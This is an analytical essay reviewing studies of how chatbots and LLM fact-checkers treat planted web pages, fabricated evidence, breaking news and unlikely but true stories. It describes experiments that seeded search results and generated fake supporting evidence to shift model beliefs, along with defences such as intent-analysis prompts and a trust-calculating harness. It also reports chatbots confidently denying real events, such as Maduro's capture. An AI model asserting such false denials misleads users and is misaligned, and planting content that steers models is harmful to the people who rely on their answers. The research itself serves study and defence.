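Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi measured how often chatbots repeat such material. They invented 56 topics in business, health, law, politics and technology, after checking that there was little or nothing about them online. Some were rumours about real events, such as a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all painted red. Others were newly coined terms, old terms with new meanings, new names for familiar ideas, and conspiracy theories. The researchers chose harmless subjects, published one web page on each, and took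 the pages down afterwards.

They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and got 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 156 of them (31%). Seven of these only listed a link. The other 149 cited the page or used its content, and 40 of those (26.8%) included a warning.

The 31% figure depends on the mix of pages the researchers chose to publish, so it is not the chance that a chatbot will repeat a given hoax. Some pages were much easier for search engines to find than others. The 15 least visible never appeared in any answer, and excluding them raises the figure to 42%.

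An appearance also does not always mean that the chatbot was fooled. If somebody asks what a newly coined term means and only one web page defines it, a chatbot that gives that definition with a link has answered fairly. The rumours about real events are a better test, and they had the highest odds of appearing. One rumour claimed that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were political branding, and all nine answers about it cited the planted page. Conspiracy questions had the lowest odds. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may make the models more cautious, but they did not test this.

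Users who asked in a sceptical tone got the planted page nearly as often as other users. The table sums the paper's counts for the three chatbots, with 168 answers for each tone.

| Tone of the question | Planted page appeared | Warned, when the chatbot cited or used it | Cited or used it without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 57 (34%) | 14 of 55 (25%) | 41 (24%) |
| Neutral | 52 (31%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 42 (25%) |
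| Sceptical | 47 (28%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 26 (15%) |

Guerra and colleagues conclude that scepticism offers limited protection. The differences in the first column could be due to chance, and their analysis rules out an effect as large as halving the odds. The sceptical user did better in the last column, receiving the planted content without a warning 26 times, compared with 42 for the neutral user. However, the answers cover the same 56 topics, so this difference of 16 is less certain than it would be if every answer were independent.

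Because all 56 topics were invented, the extra warnings may reflect scepticism towards everything instead of better judgment. The sceptical prompts also only expressed doubt or asked whether something was plausible. They did not ask the chatbot who had published the page or whether anyone independent had confirmed it.

### Before and after a fact-check

Guerra and colleagues planted their own stories, whereas Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on claims that were already circulating. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after, counting an error once even if several models made it.

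Many answers improved after Full Fact published its articles. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real before publication and gave correct answers afterwards. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's articles to correct their answers about a fake picture of burning ambulances and a false story that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

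In five of the six later errors, at least one model repeated an earlier mistake. Two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. In the sixth, a new error, Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

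The drop from 33 to six fits the view that these systems depend on others to refute false claims. Full Fact does not say how many claims it asked about, so these figures cannot be converted into error rates. It also had no comparison group of false claims that nobody fact-checked, so some answers may have improved because other news outlets had covered the story by then.

The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT service, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the models tested were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran that check only after Full Fact had contacted it, when the website could presumably find the published fact-checks, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemini would have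 answered on the first day.

OpenAI's point about images is more serious, because 27 of the 33 early errors concerned pictures or videos. A model can't work out whether a burning building is in Glasgow or Tel Aviv by thinking about who would gain. Base rates could help a little. People often put new captions on old footage during a war, and a model that considered this would be slower to confirm any dramatic clip. It would also have to avoid dismissing real clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and said so again after the fact-check.

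### Scores before the evidence arrives

Full Fact asked its questions in two rounds, one before and one after a particular article appeared. LiveFact, Xu and colleagues' benchmark of news claims, covers the evidence from three days before a headline to three days after it.

Most claims were still undecidable at the earliest stage, so always answering "ambiguous" would have been more accurate than any of the 18 models in the main comparison. Macro F1 is more informative here because it weights "real", "fake" and "ambiguous" equally.

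| Model | Accuracy three days before | Macro F1 three days before | Accuracy three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84% | 0.30 | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 0.61 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.64 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0.60 | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 0.54 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 0.54 | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 0.51 | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 0.34 | 69% |

Qwen3-235B was the most accurate model once coverage was available, but it was much too quick to give a verdict before then. Reading evidence well and noticing that it is missing seem to be different skills. Xu and colleagues class Llama-3.1-8B as aware of uncertainty because of its early score. But it got only half the claims right at the end, when two-thirds of them had a definite answer, so it may simply answer "ambiguous" too often.

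Xu and colleagues also scored the early answers against how each claim eventually turned out. A model that correctly judged the 694 claims that the early evidence could settle and answered "ambiguous" to all the others would score about 49%, because a third of the claims were written to stay ambiguous. GPT-5.2 scored 48%, but gpt-oss-120b scored 56%, so it must have guessed some outcomes before there was evidence for them.

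The paper treats such guesses as a sign of bias, and a fact-checker that presented them as verdicts would mislead people, but they still contain information. A checker could report that the evidence doesn't settle a claim and also that the claim is 70% likely to be true, but LiveFact accepts only one label, so it can't reward this. The 56% is weak evidence that the models judge news well, since they may have recognised something in the machine-written wording of the false claims.

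### Why both kinds of test are needed

Dermatologists in India cited bixonimania, which nobody designing an experiment would have planned. The case showed how a false claim can get from a blog post into a medical journal, and how long it can stay there. An ethical experiment can't follow that route to the end, because it would have to let other people rely on the falsehood. Guerra and colleagues had good reasons to choose harmless topics and remove their pages, but this meant they couldn't observe whether anybody would have copied the pages.

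Field cases can't show how often this happens, because a fake disease that no chatbot mentioned would not have had a feature in *Nature*, as bixonimania did. Guerra and colleagues, by contrast, counted the 348 answers in which their pages did not appear. They could also ask the same question in three tones and compare the results, whereas nobody can repeat the bixonimania test now that the web is full of articles explaining the hoax.

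Because this was a field case, Osmanovic Thunström also can't separate the effect of the journal citation from that of the preprints, or the effect of live search from that of training data. A controlled study could isolate the effect of a citation by publishing some invented topics with one and others without, but planting citations in real journals would be unacceptable.

The data-void study and the bixonimania project both lack true stories to compare with the invented ones. Real rare diseases can also have strange names, one small preprint and no coverage. To find out whether a chatbot can tell such diseases from bixonimania, researchers would have to ask it about both and count how often it wrongly dismisses patients who have the real ones.

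## When the unlikely story is true

News outlets choose events partly because they are unusual, such as a building worker surviving a steel rod through the head. A checker that rejects unlikely stories will therefore raise many of its false alarms on the reports that people most want checked.

Overall accuracy can hide this fault. Suppose a checker reads 950 ordinary stories, of which 10 are false, and 50 startling ones, of which 20 are false. If it accepts every ordinary story and rejects every startling one, it is right 96% of the time, compared with 97% for accepting every story. It catches two-thirds of the falsehoods, but it also rejects all 30 of the startling stories that are true.

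### A steel rod and an asteroid

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, used GPT-4o for two checkers. One received only a video's frames and text, and looked for contradictions, signs of editing, faulty logic and manipulative language. The other searched the web. A small model trained on labelled videos then combined their answers into a verdict.

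A genuine Chinese video reported that a man fell at a building site and a steel rod went in at his armpit and through to the back of his head. The content checker called this "highly improbable" and judged the video fake. Its instructions told it not to reject a video solely for being implausible when there was no sign of editing. But the checker gave other reasons too, including that the video showed text instead of footage and mentioned a "second episode". A rule against relying on implausibility alone has little effect if the model can always find a second reason.

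The search-based checker found no credible report of the accident and, without searching again, also concluded that the video was fake. According to Luo and colleagues, it overlooked that the accident may have happened where there is little reporting in English, that local outlets may have used other words for it, and that date limits may have excluded the right pages.

The same reasoning worked on a TikTok video claiming that an asteroid had hit the Moon. Both checkers correctly called the video fake, noting that no credible source had reported the impact. A steel rod through the head and a newsworthy asteroid strike are both improbable, but only the asteroid strike would have made headlines around the world.

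The content checker also rejected a genuine video about Joe Biden because the video gave the date as 29 February 2024. The checker treated that date as impossible, although 2024 was a leap year. Judgments of plausibility depend on background facts, which the model can get wrong.

Luo and colleagues count the videos for every combination of verdicts. Adding up their counts gives each checker's false alarms.

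| Videos | Checker | Real videos called fake | Fake videos caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Content only | 14 of 238 (6%) | 153 of 304 (50%) |
| Chinese | Web search | 95 of 238 (40%) | 217 of 304 (71%) |
| Chinese | Combined verdict | 54 of 238 (23%) | 280 of 304 (92%) |
| TikTok | Content only | 72 of 200 (36%) | 54 of 99 (55%) |
| TikTok | Web search | 101 of 200 (51%) | 85 of 99 (86%) |
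| TikTok | Combined verdict | 22 of 200 (11%) | 81 of 99 (82%) |

Luo and colleagues say the content checker relied too much on plausibility, but their evidence is a single case. On the Chinese videos, it wrongly rejected only 14 real ones, so this reliance can't have done much harm there. The search-based checker raised more false alarms on both sets, although the counts don't show how many came from treating missing coverage as disproof.

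Of the 107 TikTok videos that both checkers called fake, 54 were real. The checkers may have made the same mistakes because they ran on the same model and shared its misconceptions. The trained model correctly identified 41 of those 54 videos as real. However, Luo and colleagues chose a trained model partly because it can learn patterns peculiar to each dataset, and those patterns may not help with other stories.

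### True gossip

In 2009 the celebrity site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. The *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, broke the story of the politician John Edwards's affair, which the mainstream press had at first declined to pursue. A fact-checker that distrusted gossip or waited for a respectable outlet would have doubted both stories.

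*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested whether models doubt true gossip more than other true news. Four models labeled 1,421 true celebrity stories and 379 true hard-news stories, on subjects such as crime and politics, as real or fake from the text alone. All the stories came from the GossipCop dataset.

| Model | True celebrity stories called fake | True hard news called fake | Gap in percentage points |
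|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 |

The low rates for Claude and Gemini show that the bias isn't inevitable, but they are weaker evidence of good judgment, because a model that called every story real would never raise a false alarm. The collection that includes GossipCop dates from 2020, so the models may remember how some of these stories turned out, which they couldn't do with new gossip.

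Lai then had a model rewrite 50 of the celebrity stories in the style of hard news. DeepSeek called 5 of them fake both before and after, while GPT-5.2 called 11 fake before and 16 after. Lai concludes that writing style alone does not explain the gap. But the rewritten stories were 40% shorter and kept only about half of the names, so GPT-5.2 may have called more of them fake because it had fewer details to go on.

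Three prompts did not reliably help. One reminded the model that celebrity news is often verifiable, another told it to identify the factual claims first, and the third did both. A fourth prompt, which cast the model as a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, helped DeepSeek. With it, DeepSeek correctly judged 77 of the 155 true stories it had called fake twice under the ordinary prompt. It also caught 54% of fake celebrity stories with this prompt and 51% without it, so it had not simply become more lenient. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same prompt corrected 3 of 33 false alarms and created 7 new ones.

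The experiment doesn't show whether the expert prompt closed DeepSeek's gap. Lai did not try it on the hard news, or on the 1,172 true celebrity stories that DeepSeek had originally labelled correctly, where it might have caused new errors. Some of the 77 corrections may also be due to chance. When Lai reran the ordinary prompt, unchanged, on DeepSeek's 249 original false alarms, 94 changed to "real".

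Lai also read the reasons the models gave for 85 of their false alarms. In 35, the model treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify, and in 27 it called entertainment journalism unreliable in general (six cases showed both). Outsiders often find it hard to confirm whether a couple has separated, but that is a reason to answer "not enough information" rather than "fake". Lai's prompts allowed only "real" or "fake", so a model that could not verify a story still had to choose one.

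### "That didn't happen"

On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, *Wired* asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it, along with the search service Perplexity, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the question's premise, and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini answered correctly.

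The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024, so it would have failed to recall the capture whether or not it had happened. That failure had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was not evidence either way. If the capture had supposedly happened in 2020, the same failure would have been strong evidence against it and would have justified ChatGPT's denial, because the training data would almost certainly have mentioned a real capture.

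The same confusion may explain why the models in Zhang and Stadie's forecasting study flagged 46% of genuine news passages as invented. People faced a similar problem on the morning of the raid. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes pictures of Maduro under guard that spread online after President Trump had announced the operation. The pictures were fake but the capture was real, so a checker that exposed the pictures could easily have concluded that the capture hadn't happened.

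ChatGPT also gave reasons why somebody might wrongly believe in the capture, including "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Anyone can find such reasons for almost any startling report, true or false, so finding them is not evidence that the report is false.

Even without searching, a model could have done better by treating the question as evidence. Suppose the chance that such a raid had taken place was 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that two users in a million would ask about it on a day when nothing had happened, and 10,000 in a million on a day when the raid had happened. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 5,000 and a probability of about 83% that the raid was real. That is a very good reason to look the story up, though not enough to confirm it.

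ChatGPT did not look it up. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked it the same question two days later and got a correct answer based on a web search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) points out that nobody is likely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference was whether it searched. Searching takes time and money, and companies use automatic systems to decide when a question needs it. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use less computation on the answer.

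In Full Fact's tests, chatbots accepted false claims far more often than they rejected true ones. A chatbot rejected something real in at least four of the 39 cases. Two were the genuine market fire and the mayor of New York, and in another Grok denied that the political party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. But fact-checkers mostly pick claims that turn out to be false, which gives a chatbot few chances to reject a true one.

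### When the model has the evidence and still says no

Searching does not always solve the problem, because a model may stick to its first belief after reading good evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. From Wikipedia's current events page, they took 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that happened after the models' cutoffs. The models had called all of these claims false without evidence. Sun and colleagues then gave them accurate evidence from the sources Wikipedia cited.

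In a separate test, they took older claims that the models had judged correctly from memory, altered the evidence to support the opposite verdict, and gave it to the models. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Model | Still rejected true new events after accurate evidence | Kept a correct verdict after misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 51% |
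| DeepSeek-v3 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 62% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 74% | 55% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 49% |

A perfect checker would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. Llama3-8B looks excellent in the middle column, but its score in the last column suggests it accepted almost anything it read. DeepSeek-v3 resisted misleading evidence best, but it still rejected 43% of the true events when given accurate reports. Larger models may do better. In the Llama3 family, the 70-billion-parameter version was much better than the smaller ones at accepting accurate evidence while resisting misleading evidence. All seven models in the table are old by late 2026. The test also doesn't measure how often models initially reject new events, because Sun and colleagues kept only the claims the models had rejected.

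One proposed method for choosing between memory and evidence has the model judge a claim several times from memory and several times with the evidence. The system uses the answer from memory only if it is clearly more consistent. On a test in which half the evidence was false, six models using this method had an overall accuracy of 57–63%. For new events, consistency is a poor guide to what a model knows. GPT-4o-mini gave the same wrong verdict every time on 86% of the new claims.

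Sun and colleagues also report that models are more confident in refuting false claims than in confirming true ones. Their evidence is that most of the verdicts that were both consistent and correct were refutations. This may partly reflect the test material. Many of the claims came from PolitiFact and Snopes, and a collection with more false claims than true ones gives models more chances to refute a claim correctly.

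### The crowd at the council meeting

Asking "who would organise that?" can also lead a checker to reject a true story. In 2018 a report spread in New Orleans that some of the people who had spoken up for a new gas-fired power plant at public meetings were paid actors. Entergy New Orleans, the utility that wanted to build the plant, at first denied any involvement, according to Earthjustice's *At Power Plant Approval Meeting, Paid Actors Spoke*. (Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, opposed the plant.)

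A sceptical checker could have made a good case against the report. People in political disputes often accuse the other side of paying its supporters. A utility that needed the council's approval would be taking a large risk by deceiving the council, and it would have to trust a group of strangers to keep the secret.

The report was true. The city council appointed two investigators, whose findings are in Coman and Johnson's *Independent External Investigation* (2018). They found that paid actors had attended meetings on 16 October 2017 and 21 February 2018, according to ThinkProgress's *City council fines Entergy New Orleans $5 million for using paid actors*. They concluded that Entergy "knew or should have known" about the payments, according to The Lens, a local news site.

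The sceptical case wrongly assumes that the company would have had to recruit a crowd itself. A firm called Crowds on Demand recruits crowds for its clients. Entergy said it didn't know that a public affairs contractor had hired the firm, and two men from out of town appear to have recruited the actors. The scheme therefore needed a contract and two recruiters, and the company that stood to gain didn't have to make the arrangements. The Lens reported that the actors were part of a $1.3 million campaign for a $211 million plant, so the campaign cost about 0.6% of the plant's price.

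The punishment was also smaller than a checker might have assumed. The $5 million fine was about 2.4% of the plant's price, though the New Orleans City Council called it the largest single penalty it had ever imposed (*Council Announces $5M Fine and Penalty Procedure for Entergy*, 2018). The Associated Press (2019) reported that the council approved the fine unanimously on 21 February 2019 but let the plant go ahead.

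Entergy still disputed part of the finding. It said letters showed that its contractor, Hawthorn, had assured it nobody was being paid, according to Loyola Maroon's *Investigation sheds light on possible Entergy dishonesty*. A fact-checker would therefore need to treat "actors were paid to support the plant" and "Entergy knew that actors were paid" as separate claims, with stronger evidence for the first.

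Asking who would gain pointed in the right direction here, since Entergy wanted the plant. To judge how hard a scheme would be to organise, a checker should find out whether anybody sells it as a service, and at what price. One true case doesn't mean most accusations of paid crowds are true, and a low prior may have been reasonable before The Lens and the investigators produced evidence. But a checker should not lower the prior further because it can't imagine an organiser, since that reflects the limits of its own knowledge.

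### When silence should count

The steel-rod accident and the asteroid raise the question of what an AI checker should do when its search finds nothing. Some developers forbid it to treat a lack of evidence as disproof. For example, in *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), language models wrote about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, and another model checked samples of their claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. The checker could answer "refuted" only if a statement in the evidence contradicted the claim. If an article said that a school was founded in 1920 and the evidence mentioned only its location, the checker had to answer "insufficient".

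Saeed and Razniewski argue that without this rule, a checker confuses "the evidence does not mention it" with "the evidence contradicts it", which inflates the number of errors it finds. Their program also changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the checker's explanation contained phrases such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the refutations. Even so, a person who reviewed 33 refutations based on Wikipedia agreed with 82% of them, compared with 88% of the "supported" verdicts and 94% of the "insufficient" ones.

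For articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker found 68.4% of claims supported and 1.2% refuted, with insufficient evidence for 30.5%. If missing evidence had counted as disproof, almost 32% of claims would have appeared false. Saeed and Razniewski had good reason to avoid this, because Wikipedia leaves out most details about most things.

But the 1.2% is not a reliable estimate of how many claims were false. A model could invent a school's founder, motto and curriculum, and if nobody had written about them, the checker would label every claim "insufficient". The checker could label an error "fabricated entity", but under the rule it would need a source stating that the thing did not exist. As the shark rumour showed, people seldom publish such statements before somebody has made the false claim.

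PolitiFact has the opposite policy. It puts the burden of proof on the speaker, so missing support can justify a verdict of false. As with the accusation against the manufacturer, the right policy depends on whether a true story would have coverage by now and whether the search would find it. The table applies invented figures to four claims, assuming that each has an even chance of being true before the search and that false stories have no coverage.

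| Claim | A true story would have coverage | The search would find it | Chance the claim is true after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid has hit the Moon | 99% | 98% | 3% |
| A school's founding year, checked against Wikipedia | 20% | 100% | 44% |
| A steel rod injured a worker in China, searched for in English | 50% | 20% | 47% |
| US forces have captured Maduro, with no search | 99% | 0% | 50% |

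A search that finds nothing nearly refutes the asteroid claim, but it is almost no evidence against the claims about the school and the worker. No search took place for the Maduro claim, so the lack of results is not evidence either way. A checker should follow LLMpedia's rule for small details, obscure places, private lives and very recent events. The checker can count a lack of results against a claim when the event, if real, would have been large and public, reporters have had time to cover it, and the search covered the right languages and dates.

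The starting probability matters too. Suppose a search finds no coverage of a claim. For that to bring the claim below a 5% chance of being true, the search must have been likely enough to find coverage if the story were true. If the claim started at 50%, the search needed a 95% chance of finding it. If the claim came from a source that is right nine times in ten, the search needed a 99.4% chance. If the claim started at 10%, it needed only 53%. A checker that starts with a low probability can therefore "refute" a claim with a poor search, which is how it comes to reject true stories that sound unlikely.

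Checkers seldom have a measure of how good their searches are, but they can test them. Before concluding that the steel-rod accident never happened, the search-based checker could have looked for a few Chinese building-site accidents known to be real. If it couldn't find those either, its failure to find this one would have been very weak evidence against the story.

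## Prompts and tools that make models consider motive

Developers can try to make a fact-checker consider motive without retraining the model, by changing its prompt, adding a step or moving part of the calculation into ordinary software. But if a checker already rejects too many true stories, simply telling it to be suspicious will make it reject more of them. The instruction helps only if it directs suspicion at false stories. Adding a sentence about intentions and incentives to the prompt brought models' ratings of sponsored videos closer to the rational model of vigilance. A forecasting system whose prompt stressed base rates did better on genuine news but still rated invented news as true.

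To tell whether such methods improve a checker's judgment or just make it more suspicious, researchers need to test them on true claims from people who gain by making them. Suppose a checker gives the following average probabilities that claims are true, and a developer tries two new prompts. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | Original | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, from a source with something to gain | 60% | 40% | 40% |
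| True, from a source with something to gain | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| True, from a source with nothing to gain | 80% | 60% | 80% |

Prompt A lowers every claim's score by 20 points. Prompt B makes the checker look for evidence outside an interested source's control, which true claims have more often than false ones. The two prompts would score equally in an experiment that used only false claims.

### Asking about intent before truth

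Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, had models analyse an author's intent before judging the article. They first worked with experts from accredited fact-checking organisations to build MALINT, a corpus of 1,600 English news articles. Annotators labelled 584 of the articles as disinformation and marked the author's intent in each, allowing more than one per article.

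| Intent | Example from the guidelines | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining the credibility of public institutions | Governments use vaccines to control the population | 321 |
| Undermining international organisations and alliances | NATO will drag peaceful states into war | 234 |
| Promoting social stereotypes and antagonisms | Ukrainian refugees are dangerous | 222 |
| Changing political views | Mainstream politicians are traitors who serve global elites | 197 |
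| Promoting anti-scientific views | Medicine exists to make money, not to cure people | 154 |

Intent was harder to judge than truth. Before discussing their answers, two annotators agreed on 85% of the truth labels and 65% of the intent labels.

The prompting method has two steps. The model first receives an article and definitions of the five intents, and answers yes or no, with a reason, on whether the article shows each one. It then receives the article again with its own analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, and decides whether the article is disinformation. Modzelewski and colleagues call this inoculation, after the psychological theory that people resist persuasion better if they have received a warning and counter-arguments in advance.

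The tests of intent analysis used five models, none of them recent by late 2026: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model was given three ordinary prompts, ranging from a bare question to detailed reasoning instructions, with and without the intent analysis. The tests covered MALINT and five other collections, one of which included articles in six languages besides English. The score is F1 for the label "disinformation".

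| Texts | F1 without intent analysis | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
| All English texts | 0.716 | 0.778 |
| English news articles | 0.731 | 0.805 |
| English posts on X | 0.686 | 0.720 |
| English texts from after the models' knowledge cutoffs | 0.789 | 0.849 |
| German | 0.794 | 0.911 |
| Estonian | 0.716 | 0.892 |
| Polish | 0.709 | 0.846 |
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.828 |
| French | 0.611 | 0.749 |
| Russian | 0.619 | 0.735 |

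The gain on texts from after the cutoffs matters most for new stories, because the models couldn't have remembered a verdict on them.

The method did worst on short posts. On a collection of X posts about COVID-19, the intent analysis lowered the score in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt. Modzelewski and colleagues describe the gains on this collection as modest, but the average score fell from 0.767 to 0.763. They suggest that a post gives a model too little context to work out an intent.

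It isn't clear why the method works when it does. In a separate test, the five models were poor at naming all the intents in a text, with F1 scores of 0.40 to 0.57, whereas the best small models trained on MALINT reached about 0.82. The analysis a model read in the second step was therefore often wrong. Modzelewski and colleagues report that correct analyses generally went with better verdicts, but in 10 of their 25 combinations of model and intent, the verdicts were better on articles whose intent the model had misjudged. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because the two groups of articles may have contained different shares of disinformation, which affects F1. The warning in the second step may have caused some of the improvement by itself.

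General suspicion could also raise these scores. Nearly half the articles in the multilingual collection are disinformation, and a checker that called every article disinformation would score about 0.66, which is better than the models did in French or Russian without the intent analysis. Scores that low suggest that the models were letting a lot of propaganda through. These two invented checkers each read 490 pieces of disinformation and 510 credible articles:

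| Checker | Disinformation flagged | Credible articles flagged | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50% | 5% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 25% | 0.78 | 1.5 |

The suspicious checker has a much higher F1, but it flags five times as many credible articles and is slightly worse at telling credible articles from non-credible ones. Modzelewski and colleagues report F1 without the false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how much of their gain comes from flagging more articles rather than from telling them apart better.

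MALINT also doesn't test true claims from interested sources. The annotators marked intent only on disinformation, on the assumption that credible content "by its nature, is free of such intent". But plenty of true stories come from people who want to damage an institution. A 1972 report that US health officials had left Black men's syphilis untreated would have undermined trust in public institutions and medicine. The guidelines list "falsely exposing corruption" as a way of undermining institutions, so a model can't tell an honest exposé from a malicious one without first determining whether the story is false, which the intent analysis is supposed to help it do.

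The five intents are also a poor guide to who profits. Our investor accuses a manufacturer of faking safety tests to make its shares fall, a motive that matches none of the five. Only the description of anti-scientific views mentions financial gain, such as from selling fake remedies.

### A warning in front of the evidence

A model may reject a false claim shown without evidence, then accept it once someone supplies convincing support. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Facade of Truth* with 4,800 false claims in eight subject areas. GPT-4.1 wrote the claims at three levels of difficulty by distorting real news articles, and invented three pieces of evidence for each.

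One claim was that a solar eclipse on 2 July could disrupt phone signals across Latin America for hours. The first piece of evidence was a comment from someone who guessed they would be offline that day. GPT-4.1 pointed out that the comment had no source and rewrote it to fix this. After three rounds, the evidence was a segment on Televisión Nacional de Chile in which local astronomers explained how the eclipse could affect satellites.

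The models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. On the hardest claims, GPT-5's average was 1.94 with no evidence and 1.72 with the crude first drafts. It rose to 3.57 after one rewrite and 3.91 after three. Across all seven models and all levels of difficulty, evidence from the third round raised belief by 93%. That percentage makes the effect seem larger than it is because the scale starts at 1. On the easy claims, for example, GPT-5's score rose 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, which is still slightly on the side of disbelief.

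Some of the rise is reasonable. The prompt told the models to judge each claim on the evidence provided, and two experts, asked not to look anything up, rated 89.5% of a sample of that evidence as at least moderately credible. Wan and colleagues call the evidence hard to falsify, but a checker with a search engine could look for the Chilean broadcast, and failing to find it would be a good reason for doubt.

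Their remedy, Deceptive Intent Shielding, adds an analyst. Before the main model sees a piece of evidence, another model reads it and describes the intent behind it, such as selective citation or misleading framing. The software puts that description in front of the evidence, and the main model then rates the claim. These are the average ratings for the hardest claims:

| Main model | No evidence | Invented evidence | Analyst: GPT-4.1 | Analyst: GPT-5 | Analyst: Qwen2.5-72B |
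|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

Every analyst reduced belief, by an average of 8.4% to 40.9% depending on the combination of models. GPT-4.1, which had written the invented evidence, was the best analyst. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model is good at spotting deceptive patterns like its own. A defender seldom knows which model an attacker used, so the smaller gains in the last two columns are probably a better guide to how well this works in practice. With GPT-5 as both analyst and judge, the warning removed only about a quarter of the rise in belief.

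The experiment included no true claims, so an analyst that called every piece of evidence deceptive would have been right every time.

Wan and colleagues checked whether a model can recognise the intent behind evidence, and GPT-5 succeeded about 99% of the time. But it only had to choose whether the evidence supported the claim directly, supported it indirectly or opposed it. Honest evidence for a true claim also supports that claim, so the test showed that GPT-5 could tell which side the evidence was on, not that it could detect deception.

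The warnings could seriously lower belief in true claims. GPT-4.1's warnings lowered GPT-5's belief in the hardest claims by 1.1 points. If the analyst's warnings about genuine reports were similar and had the same effect, a true claim that deserved a 4 would get a 2.9. Researchers could easily test this by giving the analyst the real news articles that GPT-4.1 used to make the false claims.

### Doing the update outside the model

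Robinson and colleagues' advice experiments did include honest advisors. Malicious advice lowered the models' success rate by about 41 points, even though the models could rate the suggested actions correctly when asked. The researchers therefore built a "vigilance harness", a program that collects these ratings and uses them to calculate how far to trust the advisor.

At each decision, the harness makes three separate calls to the model:

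- One call reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
- One rates that action from −1 (worst) to 1 (best) without seeing the advice, so a persuasive argument can't influence the rating.
- One chooses an action for itself, also without seeing the advice.

The harness keeps a running estimate of how useful the advisor is, λ, which starts at 0.5. It treats the rating *v* as evidence about the advisor:

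P(rating if benevolent) = (1 + v) / 2

P(rating if malicious) = (1 − v) / 2

Bayes' rule then gives a new probability that the advisor is benevolent:

P = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

The harness moves λ only part of the way there, and moves it less when the rating is close to zero:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ)

If the model's own choice differs from the advised action, the harness follows the advice only when λ is greater than τ, the model's success rate on such tasks without advice. Suppose τ is 0.7 and the model rates the advised action at −0.47, the average for malicious advice. Then P is 0.265 and λ falls to about 0.44, so the harness ignores the advice.

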